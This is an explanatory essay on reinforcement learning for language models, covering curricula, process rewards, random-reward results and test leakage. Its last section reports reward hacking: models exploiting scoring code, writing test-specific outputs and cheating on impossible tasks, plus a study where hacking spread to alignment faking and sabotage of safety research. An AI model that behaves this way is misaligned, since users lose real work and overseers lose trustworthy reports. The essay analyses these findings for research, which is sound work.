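The model did far better on the hardest problems after training on easier ones, even when it had never seen a problem that hard. In a further test, including simple problems still helped when the number of difficulty levels and the share of hardest problems were held fixed. Training on very simple problems alone did not work. An accuracy of 52.9% is well above zero, though, so the experiment shows a weaker effect than the theorem's complete standstill.

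Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, ask how large the gaps between difficulty levels can be. Their model has to apply L operations in the right order and receives a reward only if the final result is right. It can already perform each single operation, and has to learn which one comes next. Let Δ be the probability of a correct step minus the probability of any one unrelated result. The strength of the learning signal is then proportional to

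$$\Delta^L\,(1-\Delta)$$

With Δ = 0.5, this is 1/64 for five steps, about 1 in 65,000 for 15 steps and about 1 in 70 trillion for 45. The second factor makes the signal fade again once the model reliably solves problems of a given length.

Longer problems also have a lower Δ, because the model has to pick the right operation from a longer list. Practice on short problems raises Δ for all lengths. If the next length is only a few times longer, its signal becomes noticeable while the model is still learning from the short problems, and progress continues smoothly. If the next length is much longer, the model solves the short problems almost perfectly, and gets almost no signal from them, before it starts to get a signal from the long ones. The reward then stays flat for a long time before suddenly rising.

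Small simulations were consistent with this. A learner trained on lengths of 5, 15 and 45 together progressed from each length to the next, while one trained on 5 and 35 made no progress on 35.

Huang and colleagues also trained real language models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. In mixtures with small gaps between the lengths, accuracy on each longer length rose sharply soon after accuracy on the one before it. With large gaps, accuracy plateaued for long periods and stayed at zero on the longest numbers. For the larger of their two models, the effect of gap size is harder to isolate because the mixture with large gaps also went up to 18 digits instead of 10. For the smaller model, both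 mixtures went up to nine digits.

The problems in such a mixture don't have to be put in order, whereas Tong and colleagues' teacher had to decide when to raise or lower the level. Keeping the easy problems in the training set probably also protects the model from forgetting how to solve them. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) describes another weakness of a fixed order. A problem that was hard before training may be easy halfway through, so difficulty ratings made at the start go out of date.

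Very hard problems can still waste effort. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* sorted problems by how many attempts a base model needed to solve them. All three base models it tested gained more from problems solvable within a limited number of attempts than from problems that stayed unsolved. Huang and colleagues' theory covers only problems that are harder because they are longer, but a hard problem in real mathematics may need an idea that never comes up in the easy ones.

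### Rewarding the steps before the first mistake

Another remedy for rare success is to reward good steps inside a failed answer. This is called a process reward, while a reward for the final answer is an outcome reward. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) made the idea popular by training one reward model on each kind of feedback and using each to pick the best of 500 answers to a maths problem. The model trained on feedback about steps picked considerably better. The test involved only choosing between finished answers, and training a language model on such scores has proved more difficult.

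Liu and colleagues use a process reward model only to find the first mistake in a wrong answer. Tokens before the mistake get partial credit, usually half of what tokens in a right answer get, and the rest get none. Of 3,000 wrong answers, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake.

They proved how much rewarding the correct part of each attempt can help on a tree with H levels, where the learner chooses between two branches at each level and only one complete path is right. With outcome rewards, the learner learns nothing until it finds the whole path by chance, which takes 2^H attempts on average. For 20 levels and a step size of 1, that is about a million attempts. The first success raises the probability of each correct choice from 50% to 73%, so the second success takes only about 530 more attempts and the third about 13. With rewards for the correct part of each attempt,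 half of a beginner's attempts earn something for the first choice. The learner masters one level after another, and the number of attempts it needs grows only slightly faster than H.

This is like the combination lock that clicks at each correct number. The proof assumes that the reward model always identifies the right path, as Whitehead's critic did, but the one used in the experiments made mistakes. On a standard test, it located the first error exactly in 63% of wrong answers and placed it too late in 7%, which would reward some wrong steps.

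The gains in practice were modest. These are average scores on eight sets of maths problems:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | With credit for correct beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 44.8 |

The advantage was less than two points, which is far from exponential. This is probably because these models could already solve many of the training problems, so they were rarely in the situation that the theorem describes.

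Liu and colleagues also report that on 8 of 30 competition questions, all 32 complete attempts failed, but the model could reach the right answer when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt. The comparison somewhat favors continuing, because the model got 32 new tries from each of up to 32 beginnings, but only 32 tries in total from scratch.

When the process reward gave credit for everything before the first mistake, the model also learned to split its work into tiny steps, so that more text came before the mistake. It used 26 steps on a short algebra problem that a later version solved in four. Liu and colleagues fixed this by withholding credit from the last stretch before the mistake.

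Two older ways of using process rewards did worse than plain GRPO on both base models. *PRPO* (2026) suggests one reason why training on process rewards alone can make a model collapse. If the program compares each step's score with the average, it penalizes good steps that score slightly below average, and these penalties can conflict from one answer to the next. The paper recommends tying the step rewards to the final result. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* likewise found that rewarding both the proof steps and the finished proof worked better than rewarding either alone. In that work, a proof-checking program judges the steps, so the scores are much more reliable than a neural network's.

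### Is outcome feedback really harder to learn from?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from total rewards needs no more data than learning from step-by-step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This result is compatible with the tree theorem, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two rest on different assumptions.

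Jia and colleagues assume that the learner already has a set of recorded attempts with good *coverage*. Let C be the largest factor by which any policy under consideration takes some action in some state more often than the recorded attempts do. From n attempts with only their total rewards, a program can estimate the reward of each step, and the error in a policy's estimated return is at most about

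$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log|R|}{n}}$$

where H is the number of steps and |R| is the number of reward functions it considers possible.

Suppose a box has eight stages with two buttons each, and every correct press adds 1/8 to a total that the learner sees only at the end. A learner pressing at random picks the right button half the time at each stage, so C is 2. Attempts with the right third press score 1/8 more on average than the others. With enough attempts, the learner can detect this difference and work out the right button at every stage the same way, even though only one random attempt in 256 gets all eight right.

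If the box gives a reward only when all eight presses are right, the state has to include whether the learner has made a mistake so far. The best policy always reaches the last stage without a mistake and presses the right button there, while random pressing does so once in 256 attempts, so C is 256. For a tree with 20 levels, C is about a million. Jia and colleagues' limit therefore allows exponentially slow learning in the same case where Liu and colleagues proved that it happens.

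Language models are usually in the second situation. Jia and colleagues note that when each token is an action, the last state contains the entire text, so covering every state means covering every complete answer. Their result is more useful for tasks such as robotics, where many histories lead to the same state.

The other difference is that a language model in training has to produce its own successes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proved that learners that gather their own experience can need exponentially more of it when they are rewarded only for the outcome than when they are rewarded at each step. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) found the same gap for models that start from a trained base model. In the worst case, any method that uses outcome rewards needs exponentially many checks, relative to the answer's length, to improve much on the base model.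 Checking the answer after every token removes this exponential dependence. Outcome rewards are enough if the base model already has a reasonable chance of writing the right answer.

Jia and colleagues also proved that a designer can reward each step with its advantage without changing which policy is best. A step's advantage is how much it raises the expected final reward when some fixed policy finishes the answer, and the result holds for any choice of that fixed policy. For text, this reward is Ng and colleagues' shaping formula with expected success as the potential. Rewarding each step with its action value, without subtracting the value from before the step, can lead to a worse policy. But if the fixed policy never succeeds, every advantage is zero, as happened to VinePPO on the graphs.

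### Learning only from wrong answers

GRPO makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), Zhu and colleagues tested these two effects separately. Models that learned only from penalties for wrong answers improved on maths problems and often did about as well as models trained with PPO or GRPO. Models that learned only from rewards for right answers got better at answering on the first try, but did worse than the others when they had many tries at each problem.

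A choice between three ways to continue an answer shows how this can happen. Suppose the model picks a wrong one 60% of the time and two different correct ones 30% and 10% of the time. With a softmax and a step size of 1, one update has these effects:

| | Wrong | First correct | Second correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After a penalty for the wrong one | 44% | 44% | 12% |
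| After a reward for the first correct one | 32% | 59% | 9% |

The penalty raises the probability of both correct continuations, and raises the already likelier one more. The reward works faster, but it takes probability away from the second correct continuation as well. Many reward updates can leave the model with only one way to solve each problem.

Penalizing a wrong answer works well when most of the plausible alternatives are right, which is often true of a model well trained in mathematics. In the eight-button box, penalizing one wrong sequence would mostly shift probability to millions of other wrong ones.

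Unlike GRPO, a fixed penalty gives the model something to learn from when a whole group fails, but it can also harm training. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments, Best-of-N training penalised wrong answers most heavily when nearly all answers were wrong. The model ended up repeating the same characters, even on the five-branch graphs that plain training could solve. A stronger pull toward the original model prevented this but produced no successes. The size of the penalty on single steps also matters. When *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* gave partly correct proof steps the same penalty as plainly wrong ones, results improved on one benchmark and fell on another.

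### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Training raises its average score on a single attempt from 16% to 47.5%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve an average of 96% of the problems and the trained model only 50%.

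Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. On this view, training mostly concentrates probability on answers that the base model could already write, and may lose some of the rarer ones. (Gains from meaningless rewards also fit this view.)

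Several groups replied later in 2025. Wen and colleagues argued that a base model given hundreds of attempts often reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, so pass@k overstates its reasoning ability. Researchers at NVIDIA trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks and reported that it solved some tasks the base model failed at regardless of the number of attempts.

Liu and colleagues' experiments from 2026 include a comparison on 60 competition problems:

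| Model | k = 1, before training | k = 1, after GRPO | k = 128, before training | k = 128, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 6.5% | 15.4% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4% | 19.1% | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.6% | 28.1% | 64.1% | 68.1% |

Most of the trained models' advantage disappears with more attempts, as the sharpening view predicts, but the base models had not overtaken them by 128 attempts. The remaining gaps are only two or three problems out of 60, so they are weak evidence for new abilities. Adding credit for correct beginnings further raised all three scores at 128 attempts, to between 53.4% and 70.6%, which suggests that the loss of variety comes partly from how training assigns credit.

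The graph experiment is better evidence that models can learn something new. The model got no reward when it trained only on the large graphs, but it learned to solve them after practising on smaller ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that such results are compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings. They cite a controlled 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found real gains in ability mainly where the base model still had room to improve and the training problems were just beyond what it could do.

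On this account, each update does sharpen what the model already does some of the time, but if the problems get harder gradually enough, repeated sharpening can lead to solutions that the base model would practically never have written. The clearest examples are new combinations of steps that the model could already perform. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume in their theory that the model can already perform the individual steps, since the part of the network that carries out single operations is trained beforehand and then frozen.

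## Random and wrong rewards that still raised test scores, 2025 to 2026

If training mostly makes a model more consistent at what it can already do, the reward may not need to contain much information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train language models on maths problems, but rewarded answers at random. One model's test score still rose by 21 percentage points.

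### Five rewards for the same model

That model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Shao and colleagues trained it for 300 steps with each of five rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
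| One particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the requested format | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers picked problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded it for giving that answer. They suspect this helped because many of the wrong answers came from largely correct reasoning, and because the model had to state a readable answer to earn any reward.

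Changing the probability of the random reward made little difference to the final score. Even at a probability of 0.001, where only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains any reward, the score rose by 15 to 20 points. At a probability of zero, the score did not change.

In the Llama and OLMo model families, by contrast, test scores mostly stayed flat or fell with random and wrong rewards. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

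### A habit that happened to help

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It had no way to run the code, so it made up the output as well. Even so, 60.9% of its answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this would have given a score of

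$$0.956\times 60.9+0.044\times 28.0\approx 59.5$$

which accounts for about half of the gain.

Shao and colleagues also encouraged the habit directly, by making every answer begin with a statement that it would use Python. This raised the untrained model's score to 64.4%. One of the OLMo models already used code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were right, compared with 40% of those without, so strengthening the habit could not help it.

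This explains why the gains depend on the model, but not why a random reward would strengthen a habit at all. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average, so the updates from a random reward average to zero, as they did in the two-button box that rewarded both buttons equally often.

### Does the cap on updates favour common answers?

In the revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues make clipping their main explanation. In their experiments, GRPO made eight updates from each batch of answers. If a token's probability rises more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, clipping stops rewarded answers from raising it further, but unrewarded answers can still lower it. If the probability falls more than 20% below that value, only rewarded answers can still affect it, by raising it.

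For a common token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its rise. For a rare token with a probability of 0.02, the limit is 0.024. If a few lucky rewards raise the rare token to 0.025, further rewards have no effect, and the next unrewarded answer lowers it again. Clipping protects both tokens from large falls but limits the rise of only the rare one. Over many updates, the model should therefore choose its already common tokens even more often.

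In their experiments, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. They switched clipping off in three different ways and found no reliable gain in the score, though some individual runs still did very well.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found that two training methods that follow the true policy gradient left the score flat under random rewards, while GRPO and PPO, which both use clipping, could raise or lower it substantially. GRPO raised the score in one run and lowered it in another. In a simple choice between two equally good actions, GRPO favoured the one that was more likely at the start, and REINFORCE did not.

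Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping account. They define a random reward as a fair coin toss, independent of the problem and the answer. With settings like those of Shao and colleagues, they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, which affected at most 0.2% of tokens. In their training runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

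The factor of 17 is weaker evidence than the conflicting training runs, because it compares only the sizes of the two effects. Under a random reward, the ordinary part points in a different direction each time, while the correction from clipping may keep pointing the same way. A steady drift of 1 per step typically catches up with a random walk with steps of size 17 after about 289 steps, and 300 training steps with eight updates each make 2,400 updates.

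Chen and colleagues think clipping mainly reduces *entropy*, a measure of how varied the model's answers are. They proved that without clipping, random rewards can raise or lower entropy. When the model chooses between two options, entropy tends to fall if the more likely option has a probability below about 82% and rise if its probability is higher. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy rose without clipping and fell with it. Scores improved in some runs with clipping and some without, so lower entropy can't explain the gains.

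Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Suppose a reward-inaction learner starts by using code 65% of the time and receives random rewards. In 65% of runs it ends up always using code, and in the other 35% it never does. With the accuracies above, most runs would improve to 60.9% and the rest would fall to 28.0%, while the average stayed at 49.4%. A language model is much more complicated, but results from a handful of runs could be misleading for the same reason.

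### Had the model seen the test?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's original training data. They gave models only the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. The version of LiveMathBench they used was newer than the models.

| Test | Model | Reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | Gave the correct answer |
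|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| MATH-500 | Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| LiveMathBench | Llama3.1-8B | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen probably could not do this unless the MATH-500 problems were in its training data. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They concluded that meaningless rewards had only led Qwen to reproduce memorised answers.

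The results of Shao and colleagues on the AIME competition fit this. Random rewards raised the score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, but most such gains disappeared on the 2025 problems, which were newer than all the models. (Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.)

Leakage explains where the right answers could come from, but not why a random reward would make the model produce them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the mechanism inside the network and identifies layers that it links to a switch from reasoning to recall. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what is in dispute. The arithmetic test is newer than MATH-500, but it also consists of long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and a habit that helps with competition problems might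 not help there.

### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu offer a more mundane explanation. They compared the results in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised test results. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored lower than the original model had when tested properly. Training may therefore have taught the model little more than how to handle the test's format.

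Shao and colleagues' own measurements show that the prompt strongly affects the score. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 63.2% with a prompt from another research project, and to 68.8% with a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each problem. Training with random rewards had brought it to 70.8%, so measured against the best prompt, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 2.0. The gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 9.7.

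Wu and colleagues likewise found that Qwen's standard chat format, which separates the user's turn from the model's, greatly lowered the base model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without that format.

Chandak and colleagues compared published scores without retesting the trained models. A better set-up might have raised those scores too, so their comparison doesn't show exactly how much of each gain was real.

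### When a random reward helps

Chen and colleagues conclude that random rewards can help a model that is already strong relative to its training problems. They tested a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and the score collapsed. The score also rose with clipping. On harder training problems from past AIME competitions, this model and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training, while the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly fluctuated.

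The effect is therefore not limited to Qwen's maths models, but these experiments don't rule out leakage of test questions into the training data. Chen and colleagues say that both the original Llama model and the teacher it learned from show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

They also give a simple calculation. If n answers in a group of G are right, a correct reward gives those answers a total advantage, before scaling, of

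$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

A random reward loses all of this on average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if eight answers are right and only 1.75 if fourteen are. A strong model also gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by luck. There is good reason, then, to expect random rewards to harm a strong model less, but this doesn't explain why its score would rise. A weak model that gets only two answers right also loses 1.75.

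*Mirage or Method?* also links these odd results to how well the model can already do the task, measured by pass@k.

### Gains on new problems

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that leakage is not the whole explanation. They took saved versions of one OLMo model from different points in its original training, then trained each on newly generated arithmetic problems.

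Early versions of the model hardly improved with either correct or random rewards. The version from the end of general training initially scored 2.5%, and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. A slightly later version, which had begun training on more carefully chosen text, initially scored 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But the effect was erratic. Across twelve versions from this later stage, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

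Mao and colleagues also trained the last two of these versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average, and the earlier version gained 2.9. Both versions were rewarded for the same answers, so the quality of those answers can't explain the difference.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run's test score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Since the questions had no answers, the model can only have changed its general approach to such problems. They accept that it may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

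Even when scores rise on average over many runs, the updates may have had no consistent direction. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and the model gets each one right 78% of the time, so it solves 14% of problems. Random updates then raise its reliability to 95% per step in half the runs and lower it to 61% in the other half. These runs solve 66% and 2% of problems, an average of 34%. The average score has more than doubled, although average reliability per step is still 78%. This might explain some of the gains from low starting scores, though nobody has tested it on these models.

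No single explanation fits all of these results. Weak baselines probably explain much of the original Qwen result, and leakage probably contributed. Neither easily explains the gains Mao and colleagues reported on new problems. The role of clipping is unsettled because the experiments contradict each other.

### Checking whether the reward carried information

None of this means that correct rewards are useless, but a rising score alone doesn't show that the model learned from them. Gupta and Joshi describe a simple measure of how much a reward says about correctness:

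$$J=1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

Here ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards, and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that it rejects. A perfect checker has J = 1 and a coin toss has J = 0. The final score is a poor guide to reward quality. In one cited study, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced J to 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When half the rewards were flipped, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

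A few controls would make the evidence much better:

- Train another copy of the model with random rewards and otherwise identical settings. On MATH-500, correct rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 7.7 points more than random ones. For Mao and colleagues' OLMo model at the end of general training, the difference was 75.2 points.
- Repeat both kinds of training several times and report every run, since the best run can look impressive by luck.
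- Give the untrained model a fair test, with a suitable prompt and format, and test the trained model under the same conditions.
- Use problems written or generated after the model's original training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did significantly worse on newer tests such as the 2025 AIME.
- Try several model families. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this along with the random-reward control, because a method that works only on Qwen may just be strengthening one of Qwen's habits.

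## Reward hacking in language models and what it teaches them, 2025 to 2026

A reward can be informative and still measure the wrong thing, as with the boat that circled in the lagoon. When a program scores code by running tests, the reward depends closely on which answers pass, but some answers pass without solving the task.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's set-up. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster version of a program but instead looked up the answer that the scoring program had already calculated.

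The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. o3 did it in 30.4% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a broader set of mostly software tasks. The model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks, and METR thought this might explain the difference.

These models could tell what the user wanted, since they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. Asking for an honest solution didn't help much. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a nonprofit that has long warned about AI risk, cites a METR test of this. The rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

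Other researchers have found similar behaviour in ordinary programming. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* looks at GSO, a benchmark in which models have to make existing code run faster. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, such as storing the results of earlier calls, tailoring the code to the test inputs or deleting features. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but hacks that passed made up 18% of all attempts.

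*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to count hacks that pass the tests, using programming problems where an agent could easily write the expected outputs into its code or edit the test files. The methods were extra tests that the agent never saw, a check for edited test files, and a language model that read the solution and judged it. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little.

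### Why the shortcut gets the first reward

Suppose a model solves a hard programming task properly in 0.1% of its attempts, and in another 2% it writes code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Both kinds of answer pass the tests and earn a reward of 1. A group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one proper solution and about a 28% chance of containing at least one hack. Because hacks are 20 times as common as proper solutions, the first rewarded answer will be a hack about 20 times out of 21.

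Because GRPO gives extra weight to rare results, the hack quickly becomes more common. Later, a group might contain 15 hacks that pass and one honest attempt that fails, and training then makes honest attempts much less likely. Once every answer in the group is a hack, the updates stop, and the model has converged on behavior that almost never includes trying the proper solution.

This is like the box that gave a crumb for pressing button 3, except that the hack earns the full reward. More exploration would have helped the learner at that box find the food, but a model that has learned the hack gains nothing by switching to the proper solution, even if it finds it.

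Broken tasks are even worse. If a task's tests contradict its instructions, no honest answer can pass, so only cheating is rewarded. The US standards agency NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks in this way. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The experiment tested only finished models, but training on a few such tasks would reinforce whatever cheating the model tried on them.

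A hack has to occur before training can reinforce it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the instructions explicitly told them to look for hacks.

### What else the model learns

A model that games its tests wastes training. More seriously, it may also learn a general lesson, such as that instructions don't matter. Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tested this in a study published in November 2025.

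The researchers started with a model that had learned only to predict text. They taught it about some hacks, either by training it further on invented documents that described them or by mentioning them in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because these hacks worked on them. This training rewarded no other kind of misbehaviour.

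The model learned to hack, as expected. Around when successful hacks passed 2% of attempts, its scores also got worse on all six of the study's tests of other misbehaviour. By the end, it pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of responses on one test. On another, it sabotaged safety research in 12% of cases. When the researchers penalized hacking in a comparison run on the same tasks, the misbehaviour did not spread.

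After ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. One would expect this if the rewards covered only chats.

A much simpler change worked better. The researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that hacks were allowed, a method they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked in nearly every attempt, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

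A sensible explanation for why inoculation works is that a model that hacks without permission practises doing something it has reason to think is forbidden, whereas hacking with permission is compatible with following instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, expects this to carry over to more capable models, though not fully to sufficiently advanced ones. Inoculation also doesn't stop the hacking, so the designer still has a model that doesn't do the task.

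The study is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and picked tasks where they would work. The EleutherAI result suggests that without such help, a small training run may never produce reward hacking.

Hacking can also spread from trivial cases to serious ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of successful hacks that would do only minor harm, using a collection of 8,993 artificial tasks. The models then hacked much more often on tasks where hacking would do serious harm. Because the models learned by imitating examples, this result does not show that trial and error would have the same effect. People who checked the tasks found that 12% of the supposedly hackable ones didn't work as intended.

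### Why a trait spreads during training

Some of what models learn is harmless. MIRI recounts that at OpenAI, a reward model gave slightly higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures, OpenAI used their answers to train newer models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures persistently.

The policy gradient gives a simple account of this. Suppose a share p of a model's answers have some trait, such as mentioning goblins. Let r_T be the average reward of those answers and r₀ the average reward of the others. If a single score θ controls how often the trait appears, the average update is

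$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(r_T-r_0)$$

where α is the step size. Everything after α is the covariance between the trait and the reward, a measure of how strongly they go together. The trait spreads if answers that have it earn more, even if the designer never meant to reward it.

While a trait is rare, each update raises its share by about αp²(r_T − r₀). With α = 1 and a difference in reward of 1, a trait that starts at 1% needs about 100 updates to become common, and one that starts at 0.1% needs about 1,000. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this advantage for initially more common traits a rich-get-richer effect and uses it to argue that a model's traits before reinforcement learning deserve more attention.

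The equation would also explain inoculation. If the instructions don't permit the shortcut, answers that disregard instructions earn more than answers that follow them, so disregard for instructions spreads. If the instructions do permit it, a model that follows them can take the shortcut too, and the two dispositions earn nearly the same reward.

### Varied training and strategies that work everywhere

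Suppose a model trains on several kinds of task, and two strategies earn the full reward on each. One is a habit that works only for that kind of task, and the model initially uses it in 1% of attempts. The other is to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which works on every task, but the model initially does this in only 0.1% of attempts.

The model gets 1,200 updates. With five kinds of task, each kind gets 240. Each habit takes only about 100 updates to learn, so the model learns the habits first and then has little reward left to gain by thinking about the grader. With 20 kinds of task, each kind gets 60 updates, which is too few to learn any of the habits. But all 1,200 updates count toward the general strategy of thinking about the grader, which takes about 1,000 to learn, so the model learns that instead.

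In this example, the switch happens at about ten kinds of task. If the general strategy started ten times rarer, the switch would take about a hundred kinds and ten times as many updates. This relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. *Physics of RL* reports a boundary of roughly this shape in its toy model and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely.

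Doing what the user meant also works on every task whose reward is correct, so variety in the tasks favours this strategy as well as reward-seeking. The two differ only on tasks with flawed rewards. Suppose 3% of tasks reward only a hack, both strategies solve all the others, and reward-seeking starts in 10% of attempts. Reward-seeking then earns 0.03 more on average, and by the equation above, with α = 1, it reaches half of all attempts after about 440 updates.

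If the designer fixes nine out of ten flawed tasks, the same shift takes about 4,400 updates. Repairing tasks therefore buys time in proportion to how thoroughly the designer does it, but a small number of remaining flaws still pushes in the wrong direction. (All this assumes that nothing else in training favours the honest strategy, which is pessimistic, since developers also train for honesty directly.)

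### Measuring whether a model follows the grader

As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the user behave the same way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game-playing program whose designers rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin reveals that the program learned to run right rather than to reach the coin.

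It is harder to change what a language model believes its grader rewards, because that belief comes from everything the model has learned. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed this belief directly by training a model further on invented documents. The documents led the model to believe that its grader rewarded one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. The researchers then measured how often it chose each behaviour.

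For instance, the documents might say that graders reward short answers and users prefer long ones. If the model then writes short answers, it is following the graders' preference. Stating the two preferences in the instructions would be a weaker test, because a model might notice that it was being tested and answer accordingly.

The full paper, Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this test to versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones, so the training changed whose preferences the model followed as well as making it better at the tasks.

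This is the most direct evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it comes from a single run. The model had no safety training, which makes the effect of the rewards easier to see but also means that the result can't be taken as a measurement of any released model. In a discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one of the researchers said that they had not explored much how well the method works for other traits, such as flattery.

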